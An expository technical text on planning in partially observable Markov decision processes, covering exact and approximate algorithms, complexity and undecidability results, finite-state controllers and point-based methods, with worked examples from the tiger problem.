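Sondik's one-pass algorithm, the first exact method for finite horizons, starts from one belief and finds the best vector there. It then finds constraints that define a region where that vector is best, and looks across the region's borders for the next vector. This avoids enumeration in principle, but in practice it appears to run more slowly than enumeration, at least on problems with few states.

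Sondik also applied the idea to one action at a time, which gives the two-pass algorithm, similar in form to the witness algorithm. It seems to have attracted no attention, and nobody implemented it for more than 25 years. When Cassandra did, it was faster than every other method older than the witness algorithm.

Hsien-Te Cheng's linear support algorithm looks for witnesses only at the corners where the pieces of the current approximation meet. This is enough because the approximation is flat between corners while the true value is convex, so the gap between the two is largest at a corner. In the run above, the beliefs 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 are all corners. With two states, the corners are easy to find and the algorithm is fast. It also handles the families of problems that the witness algorithm can't solve efficiently. But the number of corners often grows exponentially with the number of states,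 so the method is useful only for problems with very few states.

Incremental pruning, by Zhang and Liu and later Cassandra, Littman and Zhang, returns to enumeration but prunes along the way. A tree's value is a sum with one term for each observation, so the planner can combine the choices for two observations, prune the partial sums, and then add the remaining observations one at a time, pruning after each. This is safe because a partial sum that is beaten at some belief is still beaten there after the planner adds the same amount to it and its rival. If no more than 20 partial sums survive any round, 15 observations and five subtrees produce at most 25 + 13 × 100 = 1,325 sums for each action, compared with about 30 billion under full enumeration.

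In their 1998 paper, Kaelbling and colleagues present the new witness algorithm, but they also describe a later algorithm, incremental pruning, as simple to implement and faster in their experience, with a similar worst-case guarantee.

Neither method scales to large problems. Experiments in "Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains" (1998) suggest that even the witness algorithm becomes impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and the mail-and-coffee robot has 400 states. The paper already relies on approximation for a hallway problem with 89 states and 16 observations.

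### Why a better exact algorithm won't help much

The limit of 15 states surely reflects, in part, the computers and algorithms of the 1990s, but there is also strong evidence that no exact method can be fast on every problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite horizon with partially observed states is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Because the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP. Almost nobody thinks such an algorithm exists, but this hasn't been proved.

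Exact planning is hard because a POMDP can encode the standard PSPACE-complete problem, a game in which two players take turns setting yes-or-no variables and the first player wins if every clause of a given formula comes out true. In the POMDP, the agent is the first player and coin flips replace the second. The initial state includes one clause, chosen at random, that the agent cannot observe. The agent sees the value of every variable and receives a penalty at the end if the hidden clause is false. It can avoid all risk of a penalty only if the first player has a winning reply to every move by the second.

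For example, take the two clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y". If the coin sets y first, the agent makes x the opposite and always avoids the penalty. If the agent has to set x first, the coin makes one clause false half the time, and that clause is the hidden one half the time, so the chance of a penalty is 1/4. An exact planner has to tell these two cases apart for any formula. The run is short, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *Erratum*, correct its length to 2n + 2 steps, where n is the number of variables.

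Planning takes polynomial time if the agent can see the state. It is NP-complete if the agent gets no observations, because a plan is then just a list of actions. Planning is the hardest of the three cases when the state is hidden and the observations are informative.

According to the 1987 paper, even unlimited computation in advance most likely cannot produce an optimal agent that then runs with polynomial time and memory at each step, because an optimal policy may have no short description.

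Planning remains hard in general even if a slightly worse policy is acceptable. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi point out that the 1987 proof shows hardness only when the allowed error is extremely small, but later proofs show PSPACE-hardness for a fixed error too.

Restricting the search to policies with short descriptions makes planning easier, but it remains hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large collection has some property. A short program can react to the whole history, and the expected reward is an average over exponentially many histories. Finding the best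 policy that uses only the latest observation and the time is NP-hard, as is finding the best memoryless policy.

### A question that no program can always answer

With a finite horizon, a planner can finish because there are finitely many policy trees. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. This holds for total reward, with or without a discount, and for average reward. The 2003 journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad range of problems in which an agent acts over an infinite or indefinite horizon with only probabilistic information about the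 state.

Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and move at random to a new state after each one, with fixed probabilities. An automaton accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. No program can decide, for every automaton, whether it accepts at least one string with probability above a threshold such as 1/2. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*, presents three proofs of this theorem. The problem is undecidable even for automata with seven states and five symbols.

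To turn an automaton into a POMDP, we treat its symbols as actions, hide its state from the agent, and give the agent the same observation at every step. We also add a "stop" action, which ends the run with a reward of 1 in an accepting state and −1 in any other. A plan is then a string followed by "stop", and an agent that never stops gets a total reward of 0.

The problem remains undecidable with a discount, even though discounting makes long strings nearly worthless. If the automaton accepts a string of n symbols with probability p, the plan is worth γⁿ(2p − 1), which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2, however large n is. A program that could always tell whether the best plan is worth more than zero could therefore decide the question about automata, which no program can do.

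A long enough finite horizon still approximates V* to any accuracy. At γ = 0.95, plans with more than 90 symbols are worth less than 0.01 in this example, so a program can try every shorter plan and report the best value to within 0.01. If it reports 0.3, the threshold question is settled. If it finds nothing above zero, the true value could be zero or 0.00005 from a plan of 180 symbols. Trying longer plans will eventually find one worth more than zero if one exists, but it will never show that none exists.

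The undecidability of the discounted problem therefore hardly matters to a designer who can tolerate an error of 0.01. The practical obstacle is PSPACE-hardness, because the number of plans to check grows exponentially with the horizon. Planning is harder without a discount, since distant rewards keep their full weight. No program can then reliably distinguish an automaton that accepts some strings with probability arbitrarily close to 1 from one that accepts every string with probability at most 1/2.

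### Informative sensors and forgetting

Hardness results describe the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Approximate planning can still be hard, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon and the size of a fine grid of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states. To avoid both kinds of growth, researchers have looked for conditions that rule out the hard cases. For a long time, most of the conditions they found were very restrictive, such as requiring every action to randomize the state so thoroughly that the past hardly matters.

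Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi put the condition on the sensor instead, since a designer usually can't change how the world moves but can often buy a better sensor. The condition, which Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour introduced in 2007, requires different beliefs about the state to lead to different predictions about the next observation. A sensor is c-observable if, for any two beliefs, the distance between the predicted observations is at least c times the distance between the beliefs, where the distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

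If the tiger is on the left with probability b, the listening sensor reports a sound on the left with probability 0.15 + 0.7b. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.8 apart in L1 distance, and their predictions, 0.50 and 0.78, are 0.56 apart. The ratio is 0.7 for every pair of beliefs, so the sensor is 0.7-observable. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, which is 1/2-observable. To their knowledge, planning was unsolved even for that sensor.

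Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain exponentially hard if the only guarantee is that each pair of states looks different. For example, suppose a sensor in a two-by-two grid of rooms reports either the row or the column, chosen at random. Any two rooms give different distributions of readings. But an agent that is equally likely to be in the top-left or bottom-right room expects the same distribution as one that is equally likely to be in the top-right or bottom-left. The sensor can't distinguish these two beliefs, so its constant is zero.

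*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* gives an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best total reward in time

H × (|Ω||A|)^(C log(|S|H/ε) / c⁴)

where H is the horizon, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and C is a fixed constant. The exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, which makes the time quasipolynomial. For a sense of scale, if n = 1,000, then n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. It is a huge improvement and still a very large number.

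The algorithm works because old observations have less and less effect on the belief. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard two sounds on the left believes with probability 0.970 that the tiger is there. A second agent discards those sounds and restarts from 0.5. If both then hear the same further sounds, the gap between their beliefs shrinks on average from 0.47 to 0.16 after two sounds, 0.07 after four and 0.03 after six. The tiger never moves in this example, so the forgetting comes entirely from the new evidence.

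The gap shrinks only on average. If the next sound is on the right, the first agent's belief drops to 0.85 and the other's to 0.15, and the gap grows from 0.47 to 0.70. Such increases make the general proof difficult. Even-Dar and colleagues had shown that the average gap shrinks polynomially, which is too slow for planning because the error at each step has to be so small that the agent would need to remember more steps than the horizon contains. Golowich and colleagues prove that it shrinks exponentially. They show that at each step either the gap depends strongly on which observation arrives, or the average reduction is larger than in the older argument.

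The planner can then use only a window of recent actions and observations. It computes a belief from the window, as if the agent had known nothing at its start, and runs the usual value recursion with windows in place of full histories. The window's length grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. With three actions and two observations, there are 1,296 possible four-step windows regardless of the run's length, while a 100-step run has about 10⁷⁸ possible histories.

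Some reachable beliefs may still be far from every belief that a window produces, but the guarantee holds because such beliefs are rare under any policy. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same forgetting for agents that have to learn the model while acting.

Even observable problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Golowich and colleagues show that one would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes time exponential in the number of variables.

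### Decodable problems

Observability requires at least as many observations as states, which a robot in a large building may not have. The row of four squares does not meet this condition because three of the squares look identical. Observability is also hard to check. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) prove in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that computing the best constant c for a given sensor is NP-hard.

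Their paper replaces observability with a weaker condition. A decoder guesses the state from a single observation, possibly at random. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. A linear program finds the best decoder for a sensor, so ρ is easy to compute.

For the tiger's listening sensor, the decoder guesses the side the sound came from and is right 85% of the time in either state. Any decoder's success rates in the two states add up to at most 1.7, so the lower one is at most 0.85. The sensor is therefore 0.85-decodable. For the four squares, the decoder reports the goal when the agent sees it and otherwise picks one of the other three squares at random, so ρ = 1/3. The sensor that reports a row or a column is 1/2-decodable. The last two sensors have an observability constant of zero.

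Even a sensor that gives no information is 1/|S|-decodable, since the decoder can guess at random. With two states, such a sensor reaches ρ = 0.5, but a belief is then a single number, so planning over a grid of beliefs takes little compute. The condition is a meaningful restriction when there are many states and ρ doesn't shrink as their number grows.

Dobson and colleagues prove that a planner can find a policy within ε of the best in time

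poly(input size) × (C₁|A||Ω||S|H/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

with fixed constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. For any fixed ρ this is quasipolynomial. The proof does not use forgetting. It goes roughly as follows.

1. After each observation, the agent also runs the decoder and records its guess. The guess carries no new information, because the agent could have made it up from the observation.
2. Since the guess is right with probability at least ρ in every state, the model can treat it as the result of a hidden coin flip. With probability ρ/2 the coin comes up heads and the guess is certainly right. Otherwise the guess may be right or wrong. The agent never sees the coin.
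3. A long run of tails is unlikely. Within the last L steps, where L is about (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε), there has almost certainly been a head. The planner ignores the rare runs in which there hasn't, at a loss of at most ε/4.
4. If the agent knew when the latest head occurred, it would know the state at that moment exactly, and could compute its current belief from what it has done and observed since then.
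5. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the latest head. Its belief is the average of the corresponding beliefs, weighted by these probabilities.
6. The planner rounds the weights to a grid. The last L steps plus the rounded weights take finitely many values, and the planner runs the usual recursion over them.

The weights replace forgetting, which the earlier proof relied on. They carry evidence from the whole history in about L numbers. Dobson and colleagues construct an example where old evidence is needed. The states fall into two groups, and the system never moves between them. Half of the readings narrow the state down to two candidates, one in each group. The other half give evidence about the group, but this evidence weakens as the number of states grows. An agent that is wrong about the group needs a number of readings proportional to the number of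 states to correct its belief, so a short window of recent observations is not enough. The sensor is still at least 1/4-decodable at any size, because a decoder can pick one of the two candidates at random.

A c-observable sensor is at least (c²/9)-decodable, so the newer theorem covers every problem that the older one does. This bound can be very loose. For the tiger's sensor it gives only 0.49/9, or about 0.05, while the true value is 0.85. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm is still faster on some observable problems, for example when the horizon is long.

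Dobson and colleagues credit OpenAI's ChatGPT with the main proof strategy for a variant of observability that measures distances by squared differences. They saw that the strategy would work for decodable problems in general and simplified the proofs.

Neither theorem applies directly to the tiger problem. Both assume that the sensor depends on the state, and possibly the time, but not on the action, and that the agent can determine its reward from the observation. In the tiger problem, the agent hears something informative only when it listens. A designer can meet both assumptions by including the last action and reward in both the state and the observation. In this modified problem, the sound after a door opens gives no information about where the tiger is, so the observability constant is zero. A decoder can still guess the side at random, which makes the modified problem 0.5-decodable,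 so the newer theorem applies.

This method would be a poor way to solve the problem. Even with ρ = 0.85, a horizon of 100 and an allowed loss of 1, the planner would have to remember 25 steps, and there are about 10²⁷ combinations of actions, observations and guesses over 25 steps. Exact value iteration needs only nine vectors for the tiger problem at γ = 0.75 with four steps to go. Guarantees of this kind show which features of a problem make planning hard, but they aren't a guide to which program to run. People mostly use methods that compute values only at sampled beliefs.

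Suppose the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations are all at most K. For a fixed sensor constant and a fixed error, Dobson and colleagues' agent and Golowich and colleagues' agent both use on the order of (log K)² bits of memory while they run. Dobson and colleagues end by asking whether an agent could use fewer, and nobody knows the answer.

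## From value function to a controller that needs no beliefs

Exact planning produces a set of alpha vectors for each number of steps to go. To act on them, the agent must update its belief at every step and then find the vector with the highest value at that belief. Both steps take a lot of arithmetic when there are many states. Kaelbling and colleagues show that in some problems the agent can skip them. The planner turns the vectors into a small graph, and the agent only has to remember its current node.

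### Linking the regions

Each useful policy tree is best over one region of beliefs, and its subtrees are useful trees with one fewer step to go. The planner can draw a node for each region, label it with the tree's first action, and draw an arc for each observation to the node for the subtree that follows. An agent then needs only its current node and latest observation to find its next node.

Trees with a common subtree share a node, which keeps the graph small. With four undiscounted steps, the tiger problem has five useful trees of 15 nodes each, or 75 nodes in all. The linked graph for all four steps has 20 nodes (3 + 5 + 7 + 5).

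This graph still has a separate layer for each step. With a discount, the layers become more alike as the horizon grows, because the last few rewards count for less. In the discounted tiger run that Kaelbling and colleagues report, the same pattern of nodes and arcs first appears with 56 steps to go and holds through step 105, when the difference between successive vectors became too small for their program to detect. This implies a strong discount, since at γ = 0.95 successive values would still differ by about 0.005 after 105 steps.

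Once the layers repeat, the planner can redirect each arc to the matching node in its own layer instead of the next one. This leaves a single layer whose arcs lead back into it, so the policy no longer depends on the time remaining. Kaelbling and colleagues call the result a plan graph, and the more general name is a finite-state controller.

### The long-run tiger policy

At γ = 0.75 or 0.95, the plan graph for the tiger problem has nine nodes. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.5 uses only five, because opening a door always returns its belief to 0.5.

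| Node | Action | Next node after a sound on the left | Next node after a sound on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | listen | One left | One right |
| One left | listen | Two left | Even |
| One right | listen | Even | Two right |
| Two left | open right door | Even | Even |
| Two right | open left door | Even | Even |

The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the other door. The remaining four nodes are for agents that start with a different belief. An agent that is initially 70% sure the tiger is on the left opens the right door after hearing the tiger two more times on the left than on the right, but opens the left door only after hearing it three more times on the right. After opening its first door, it uses the same five nodes as any other agent.

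Comparing different leads shows why the agent stops at two.

| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average sounds per round | Value from an even belief, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −73.6 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 16.3 |

A lead of three makes mistakes rarer but delays every later round. Cooper and Velasquez's agent stopped after opening its first door, so it had no later rounds to delay, and a lead of three suited it better.

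A worse sensor requires more memory. If listening is only 65% accurate, a lead of two brings the belief to just 0.775, and opening a door then loses 14.7 on average. In the plan graph that Kaelbling and colleagues give for this case, the agent waits for a lead of five. The odds are then (0.65/0.35)⁵, or about 22 to 1, so the belief is 0.957 and opening a door gains 5.2 on average. The graph grows from 5 nodes to 11, and the average number of sounds per round rises from 2.7 to 15. The best lead depends on the discount factor. It is five at γ = 0.75, but six is slightly better at γ = 0.95.

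Kaelbling and colleagues note that nobody can bound the size of the best plan graph in advance from the size of the problem. In the tiger problem, for example, opening a door is never worthwhile, whatever the discount, unless the agent's belief that the tiger is behind the other door is at least 0.9. With a sensor that is 51% accurate, the agent must hear the tiger on one side at least 55 more times than on the other to reach that belief. The plan graph therefore needs at least 111 nodes, although the problem still has two states, three actions and two observations.

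### Following the arcs

An agent running a plan graph uses its starting belief once, to pick the node whose vector gives the highest value at that belief. From then on it takes the node's action, receives an observation and follows the matching arc. If the mail-and-coffee robot tracked its belief at every step, it would need 160,000 multiplications each time to update the belief and another 400 per alpha vector to choose an action. With a plan graph of 1,000 nodes and 10 observations, it looks up one arc per step in a table of 10,000. It keeps track of a 10-bit node number instead of the 399 probabilities of a belief. Some planners, such as the one in *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025), keep a neural network at each node, but even these can discard the networks after planning and run the plain graph.

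In exchange, the designer loses the separation between state estimator and policy. If the sensor changes, the planner has to compute a new graph, as it does when sensor accuracy drops from 85% to 65%. After a failure, investigators can inspect the controller's node but not a belief.

### When the regions stop dividing

The policy can be folded into a finite graph only if a finite set of belief regions is enough to represent it. Consider a border between beliefs where the agent listens and beliefs where it opens a door. The beliefs that land exactly on this border after one more observation form a new border, because beliefs on either side of them lead to different actions. Beliefs that land on the new border form another, and so on. If this process never stops, no finite graph can represent the policy for every starting belief.

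The finitely transient policies in Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* avoid this. Whatever the agent's starting belief, after some fixed number of steps under such a policy, no belief it could hold lies on a border. The number of borders then stops growing, and the planner can find the vectors by solving linear equations.

Sondik's condition is stricter than it needs to be. The tiger policy fails it, even though the value function has only nine pieces. Suppose an agent's belief is one left sound short of the border for opening the right door. The agent can hear any number of right-left pairs, and one more left then puts its belief exactly on the border. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, found parts of Sondik's paper unclear and gave a different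 definition. They add borders for a fixed number of rounds and check whether each region then leads into a single region after each observation. The tiger policy meets this definition after three rounds.

Sawaki and Ichikawa also state a theorem that a policy with finitely many flat-sided regions passes their test exactly when its value is piecewise linear. Passing the test does guarantee a piecewise linear value, but a policy can have such a value and still fail the test. Suppose the tiger agent has two identical ways to listen, uses one when the left is more likely and the other when the right is, and never opens a door. At γ = 0.95 its value is −20 at every belief, a single flat piece, but the policy's borders multiply forever, so it fails the test. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes and Periodic Policies with Applications* also notes that a piecewise linear value does not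 require finite transience, and proposes a class of periodic policies instead.

Kaelbling and colleagues use "finitely transient" more loosely, for problems whose infinite-horizon value function has finitely many pieces. They conjecture that value iteration can solve all such problems in finite time. They also name the tiger problem as a good candidate for a counterexample, because the algorithms take longer to converge on it as arithmetic precision increases. The algorithms may converge on this problem only because of rounding. It still seems to be unsettled whether the conjecture is true and whether the tiger problem is a counterexample.

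The alternating sounds suggest where the trouble comes from. The border between listening and opening lies at a slightly different belief for each number of steps to go. With alternating sounds, an agent one sound short of the border can reach it after one step, or three, or five, and the border is slightly different each time. Each border adds its own kink to the value function, so in exact arithmetic the regions would probably keep multiplying. The layers match only once rounding merges the borders.

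Checking a finished controller is easier than finding it. The planner solves linear equations for the value vectors of the nine nodes, then applies the value recursion to them once. If the recursion returns the same nine vectors, the controller is optimal.

### Problems that need unbounded memory

An agent can need only finite memory even when its value function has infinitely many pieces. In the inspection problem, every number of tests is best for some belief, but an inspector with a known starting belief has to count only up to one fixed number.

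In other problems no finite controller is optimal even from a fixed start. Suppose the tiger never moves and the doors stay shut. At each step the agent hears one sound without penalty and names a side, earning 1 if it is right but never learning whether it was. The best policy is to name the side it has heard more often.

In any controller with N nodes, two of the N + 1 histories consisting of 0, 2, 4, … or 2N left sounds must end at the same node, say those with 2i and 2j sounds, where i < j. If 2i + 1 right sounds follow, the agent should then say "right" after the shorter history and "left" after the longer one. The controller does the same thing in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. This argument does not apply to the original tiger problem, because opening a door resets the count.

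A finite controller can lose very little. One that stops counting at a lead of ten in either direction has 21 nodes, and with 85% accurate sounds it names the wrong side in at most about three steps in 100 million over the long run. With a discount, some finite controller always comes as close to the optimum as the designer wants, but the smallest one that is good enough can be hard to find. For goals written in temporal logic, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the controller's size and that the minimum size needed is undecidable.

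### Improving a controller directly

Sondik had an algorithm that improved policies instead of values, but it was too complicated for anyone to use. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, a paper first presented in 1998, simplifies it by storing the policy as a finite-state controller throughout. Each round has three parts:

1. Solve the linear equations for the controller, which give one alpha vector per node.
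2. Apply the value recursion once to get a new set of vectors, each with an action and arcs to existing nodes.
3. Compare the sets. If a new vector is at least as good as an existing node's vector in every state, give that node the new action and arcs. If it is new but not better everywhere, add a node for it. Then remove nodes that have no vector in the new set, unless some remaining node still leads to them.

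The tiger problem shows how much the linear equations help. Start at γ = 0.95 with a single node that listens forever.

| Round | Main change | Value from an even belief |
|---|---|---|
| Start | one node that always listens | −20 |
| 1 | add two nodes that open a door, then listen forever | −20 |
| 2 | add two nodes that listen and open a door if the sound comes from the other side | −20 |
| 3 | redirect the original node's arcs to the two nodes from round 2 | 19.4 |

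In the third round, the new vector for listening is (−14.8, −14.8), which beats (−20, −20) in both states, so the algorithm changes the original "listen forever" node instead of adding one. The nodes that led to it now lead to a node that counts observations, and together they form the five-node plan graph. Solving the equations gives the graph's long-run value at once. Later rounds only improve the policy for other starting beliefs.

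Hansen proves that the algorithm gets within any chosen error of the optimum after finitely many rounds. In tests on nine small problems, it was usually much faster than value iteration. On the Shuttle problem, it took 340 seconds, while value iteration took 14,258. Five of the nine problems had small optimal controllers. On the others, the algorithm built controllers with hundreds of nodes without reaching an exact optimum. Hansen concludes that difficulty depends mainly on the size of the controller a problem needs, not on its number of states. But every round includes a full step of the value recursion, so the method, like other exact methods, was limited to very small problems.

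### Fixing the size in advance

Hansen's controllers can grow without limit, but a designer can instead fix the number of nodes and search for the best controller of that size. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) does this without using beliefs. The controller's node and the world's state together form a Markov chain, so solving a set of linear equations gives the value of any controller.

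Finding the best controller is difficult because there are so many. The tiger problem has (3 × 5²)⁵, or about 2.4 billion, controllers with five nodes and about 10²⁸ with 11. Meuleau and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard. Their exact search builds a controller piece by piece, choosing actions first. It computes an upper bound on the value of each partial controller by assuming that the agent can see the state, and discards the partial controller if another is sure to do better. The search works well with many states, but its running time rises quickly with the number of nodes.

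Another method, gradient ascent, improves a controller in small steps and may stop at one that is only locally best. It applies to controllers that choose actions and arcs at random. Randomness can make up for missing memory, as in the row of four squares, but it also makes the exact problem harder. For deterministic controllers the problem is in NP, because a program can check a proposed controller quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that for random controllers it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem not known to be in NP. This holds even for an agent that has no observations or memory and chooses its actions with fixed probabilities.

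Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on the loss caused by limited memory. It applies to any controller with B bits of memory, which means at most 2ᴮ nodes. They consider situations in which different beliefs require different actions and any wrong action loses at least a fixed amount. The bound multiplies that amount by how often such situations arise and by how much uncertainty about the right action remains given the controller's memory and latest observation.

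In one example they calculate the loss exactly. An object moves at random around a ring of K positions, and the agent earns 1 for each step on which it names the position correctly. With probability q the sensor shows the position, and otherwise it shows only how far the object has just moved. The best B-bit controller loses

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

when 2ᴮ divides K. With 16 positions, q = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, four bits are enough for a perfect score of 20. With three bits the controller can distinguish only half the positions and loses 8.6, and with two bits it loses 12.8.

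Kutay and colleagues use the same idea to design controllers. Their method, RECAP, simulates the problem to collect beliefs and keeps at most 2ᴮ of them as nodes. It chooses them partly by how much the agent would lose by acting on the stored belief instead of the true one. On 11 benchmark problems, RECAP did better than other ways of summarising the history with the same amount of memory.

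## Approximate planning: sampled beliefs and search from the current one

Exact planning could not handle a robot in a real building, so Kaelbling and colleagues approximated the value function. They ran simulations to find the beliefs an agent often holds and concentrated the approximation on those. This gave them what they considered a very good solution to a hallway problem with 89 states and 16 observations. In that problem, an exact planner with only ten useful subtrees would have to consider 10¹⁶ candidate trees for each action.

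Most later planners also focus on a small part of the belief space. Offline planners choose a set of beliefs and compute a policy for them before the agent acts. Online planners search ahead from the agent's current belief at every step.

### One vector per sampled belief

An exact planner looks for every vector that is best at some belief. A point-based planner fixes a finite set of beliefs and finds one good vector for each. Let Γ be its set of vectors with t − 1 steps to go. For a belief b with t steps to go, the planner does the following:

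1. For every action a, observation o and vector α in Γ, it computes what α contributes from each state s if the agent takes a, observes o and then follows α: g(s) = γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) α(s′).
2. For each pair of a and o, it keeps the g with the highest value b · g.
3. For each action, it adds up the vectors it kept, one per observation, and adds the immediate rewards R(s, a).
4. It keeps whichever of these sums has the highest value at b, along with its action.

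The second step reduces the computation because, at a single belief, the best plan after one observation doesn't depend on the plan after another, so the planner can choose them separately. With 16 observations and ten vectors, it makes 160 comparisons for each action instead of considering 10¹⁶ combinations.

In the tiger problem, take γ = 0.95, a belief of 0.8 that the tiger is on the left, and two steps to go. Γ holds the three one-step vectors: (10, −100) for opening the right door, (−1, −1) for listening and (−100, 10) for opening the left door. If the agent listens first, these are the values of b · g:

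| Last action | After a sound on the left | After a sound on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open right | 3.61 | −15.01 |
| Listen | −0.67 | −0.28 |
| Open left | −64.32 | −9.79 |

The agent should open the right door after a sound on the left and listen again after a sound on the right. Adding the two kept vectors to the reward of −1 gives (6.93, −16.06), which has a value of −1 + 3.61 − 0.28 = 2.33 at this belief. The vectors for opening a door first have values of −12.95 (right) and −78.95 (left), so the planner keeps the listening vector. Exact value iteration finds the same vector but has to consider 27 candidates.

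If the planner samples only the beliefs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it finds three of the five useful vectors. It misses the two for plans that open a door immediately. An agent that is certain the tiger is on the left then expects a value of 6.93, although the best plan gives 9.05. Sampling beliefs never overestimates the best value, because every vector is the value of a plan that the agent could carry out.

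### Choosing the beliefs

Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI) in 2003. It starts from the agent's initial belief and alternates between backing up values at a set of beliefs and expanding that set. For each belief in the set, PBVI simulates each action once and adds the resulting belief farthest from the current set. The set at most doubles with each expansion and contains only beliefs the agent could reach.

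PBVI has an error bound of (Rmax − Rmin)δ/(1 − γ)², where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest rewards and δ is the largest L1 distance from a reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. The bound is very loose. In the tiger problem at γ = 0.95, beliefs spaced 0.02 apart give a bound of 110 × 0.02/0.0025 = 880, while the optimal value from an even belief is 19.4. The bound also treats all reachable beliefs alike, including those an agent would reach only by acting poorly.

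Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), published by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons in 2004, measures the error directly by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value. The lower bound is a set of alpha vectors, as in PBVI. The upper bound is a set of beliefs, each with a value, and the planner interpolates between them. The interpolated values are still upper bounds because the optimal value function is convex.

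In the tiger problem at γ = 0.95, listening forever gives a lower bound of −20 at every belief. An agent that could see the tiger would collect 10 on every step, which gives an upper bound of 200. One backup at an even belief lowers the upper bound there to −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189.

HSVI walks forward from the initial belief to find where to do its backups. At each belief it takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is worse than another, further backups lower its upper bound until HSVI picks the other action instead. A planner that followed the lower bound could settle on a mediocre action and never examine a better one. HSVI then follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, weighted by the observation's probability. Finally, it backs up the beliefs it visited in reverse order, so improvements at later beliefs carry back to the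 initial one.

The walk ends at depth t when the gap is at most ε/γᵗ, where ε is the error allowed at the start. A gap at depth t is discounted by a factor of γᵗ, so it contributes at most ε to the error at the start. With ε = 1, the threshold is 13 at depth 50. By depth 106 it exceeds 220, the widest gap in the tiger problem, so no walk goes deeper.

SARSOP (2008), by Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee, is designed to sample only beliefs that the agent could reach while acting optimally. The optimal policy isn't known in advance, so the algorithm uses its upper and lower bounds on value to estimate which beliefs these are, and revises the estimate as it runs. When the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another at the same belief, SARSOP drops the worse action and all the beliefs sampled beneath it. It also discards vectors that are best only at beliefs outside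 the remaining set.

This can greatly shrink the problem. If an agent in the tiger problem starts with an even belief and keeps listening, it can reach infinitely many beliefs, one for each possible difference between the number of times it hears the tiger on the left and on the right. An optimal agent reaches only five (0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97), because it opens a door as soon as one count is two ahead of the other.

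### Acting as if the state were about to appear

The value of the fully observed problem also gives a policy by itself, called QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling tried a few years before their 1998 paper. The planner solves the MDP with ordinary value iteration and computes Q(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of seeing the state and acting optimally from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest average over its belief, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a), which requires hardly more computation than solving the MDP.

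In the tiger problem at γ = 0.95, QMDP uses Q-values of 189 for listening, 200 for opening the correct door and −100 + 190 = 90 for opening the tiger's door. At an even belief, opening either door is worth 145, so the agent listens. It opens a door only when its belief that the door is correct exceeds 0.9, which requires hearing the tiger behind the other door at least two more times than behind this one. This policy is optimal from an even start, even though QMDP overestimates the value of that start by a factor of ten.

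QMDP chooses to listen only by luck. Suppose the agent could also wait, which brings no reward and no sound. QMDP gives waiting a value of 0 + 190 = 190, one more than listening, because it assumes that the agent will see where the tiger is on the next step in either case. The agent's belief stays at 0.5 after it waits, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent that listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than the other, then opens the opposite door, has an expected discounted reward of 19.4.

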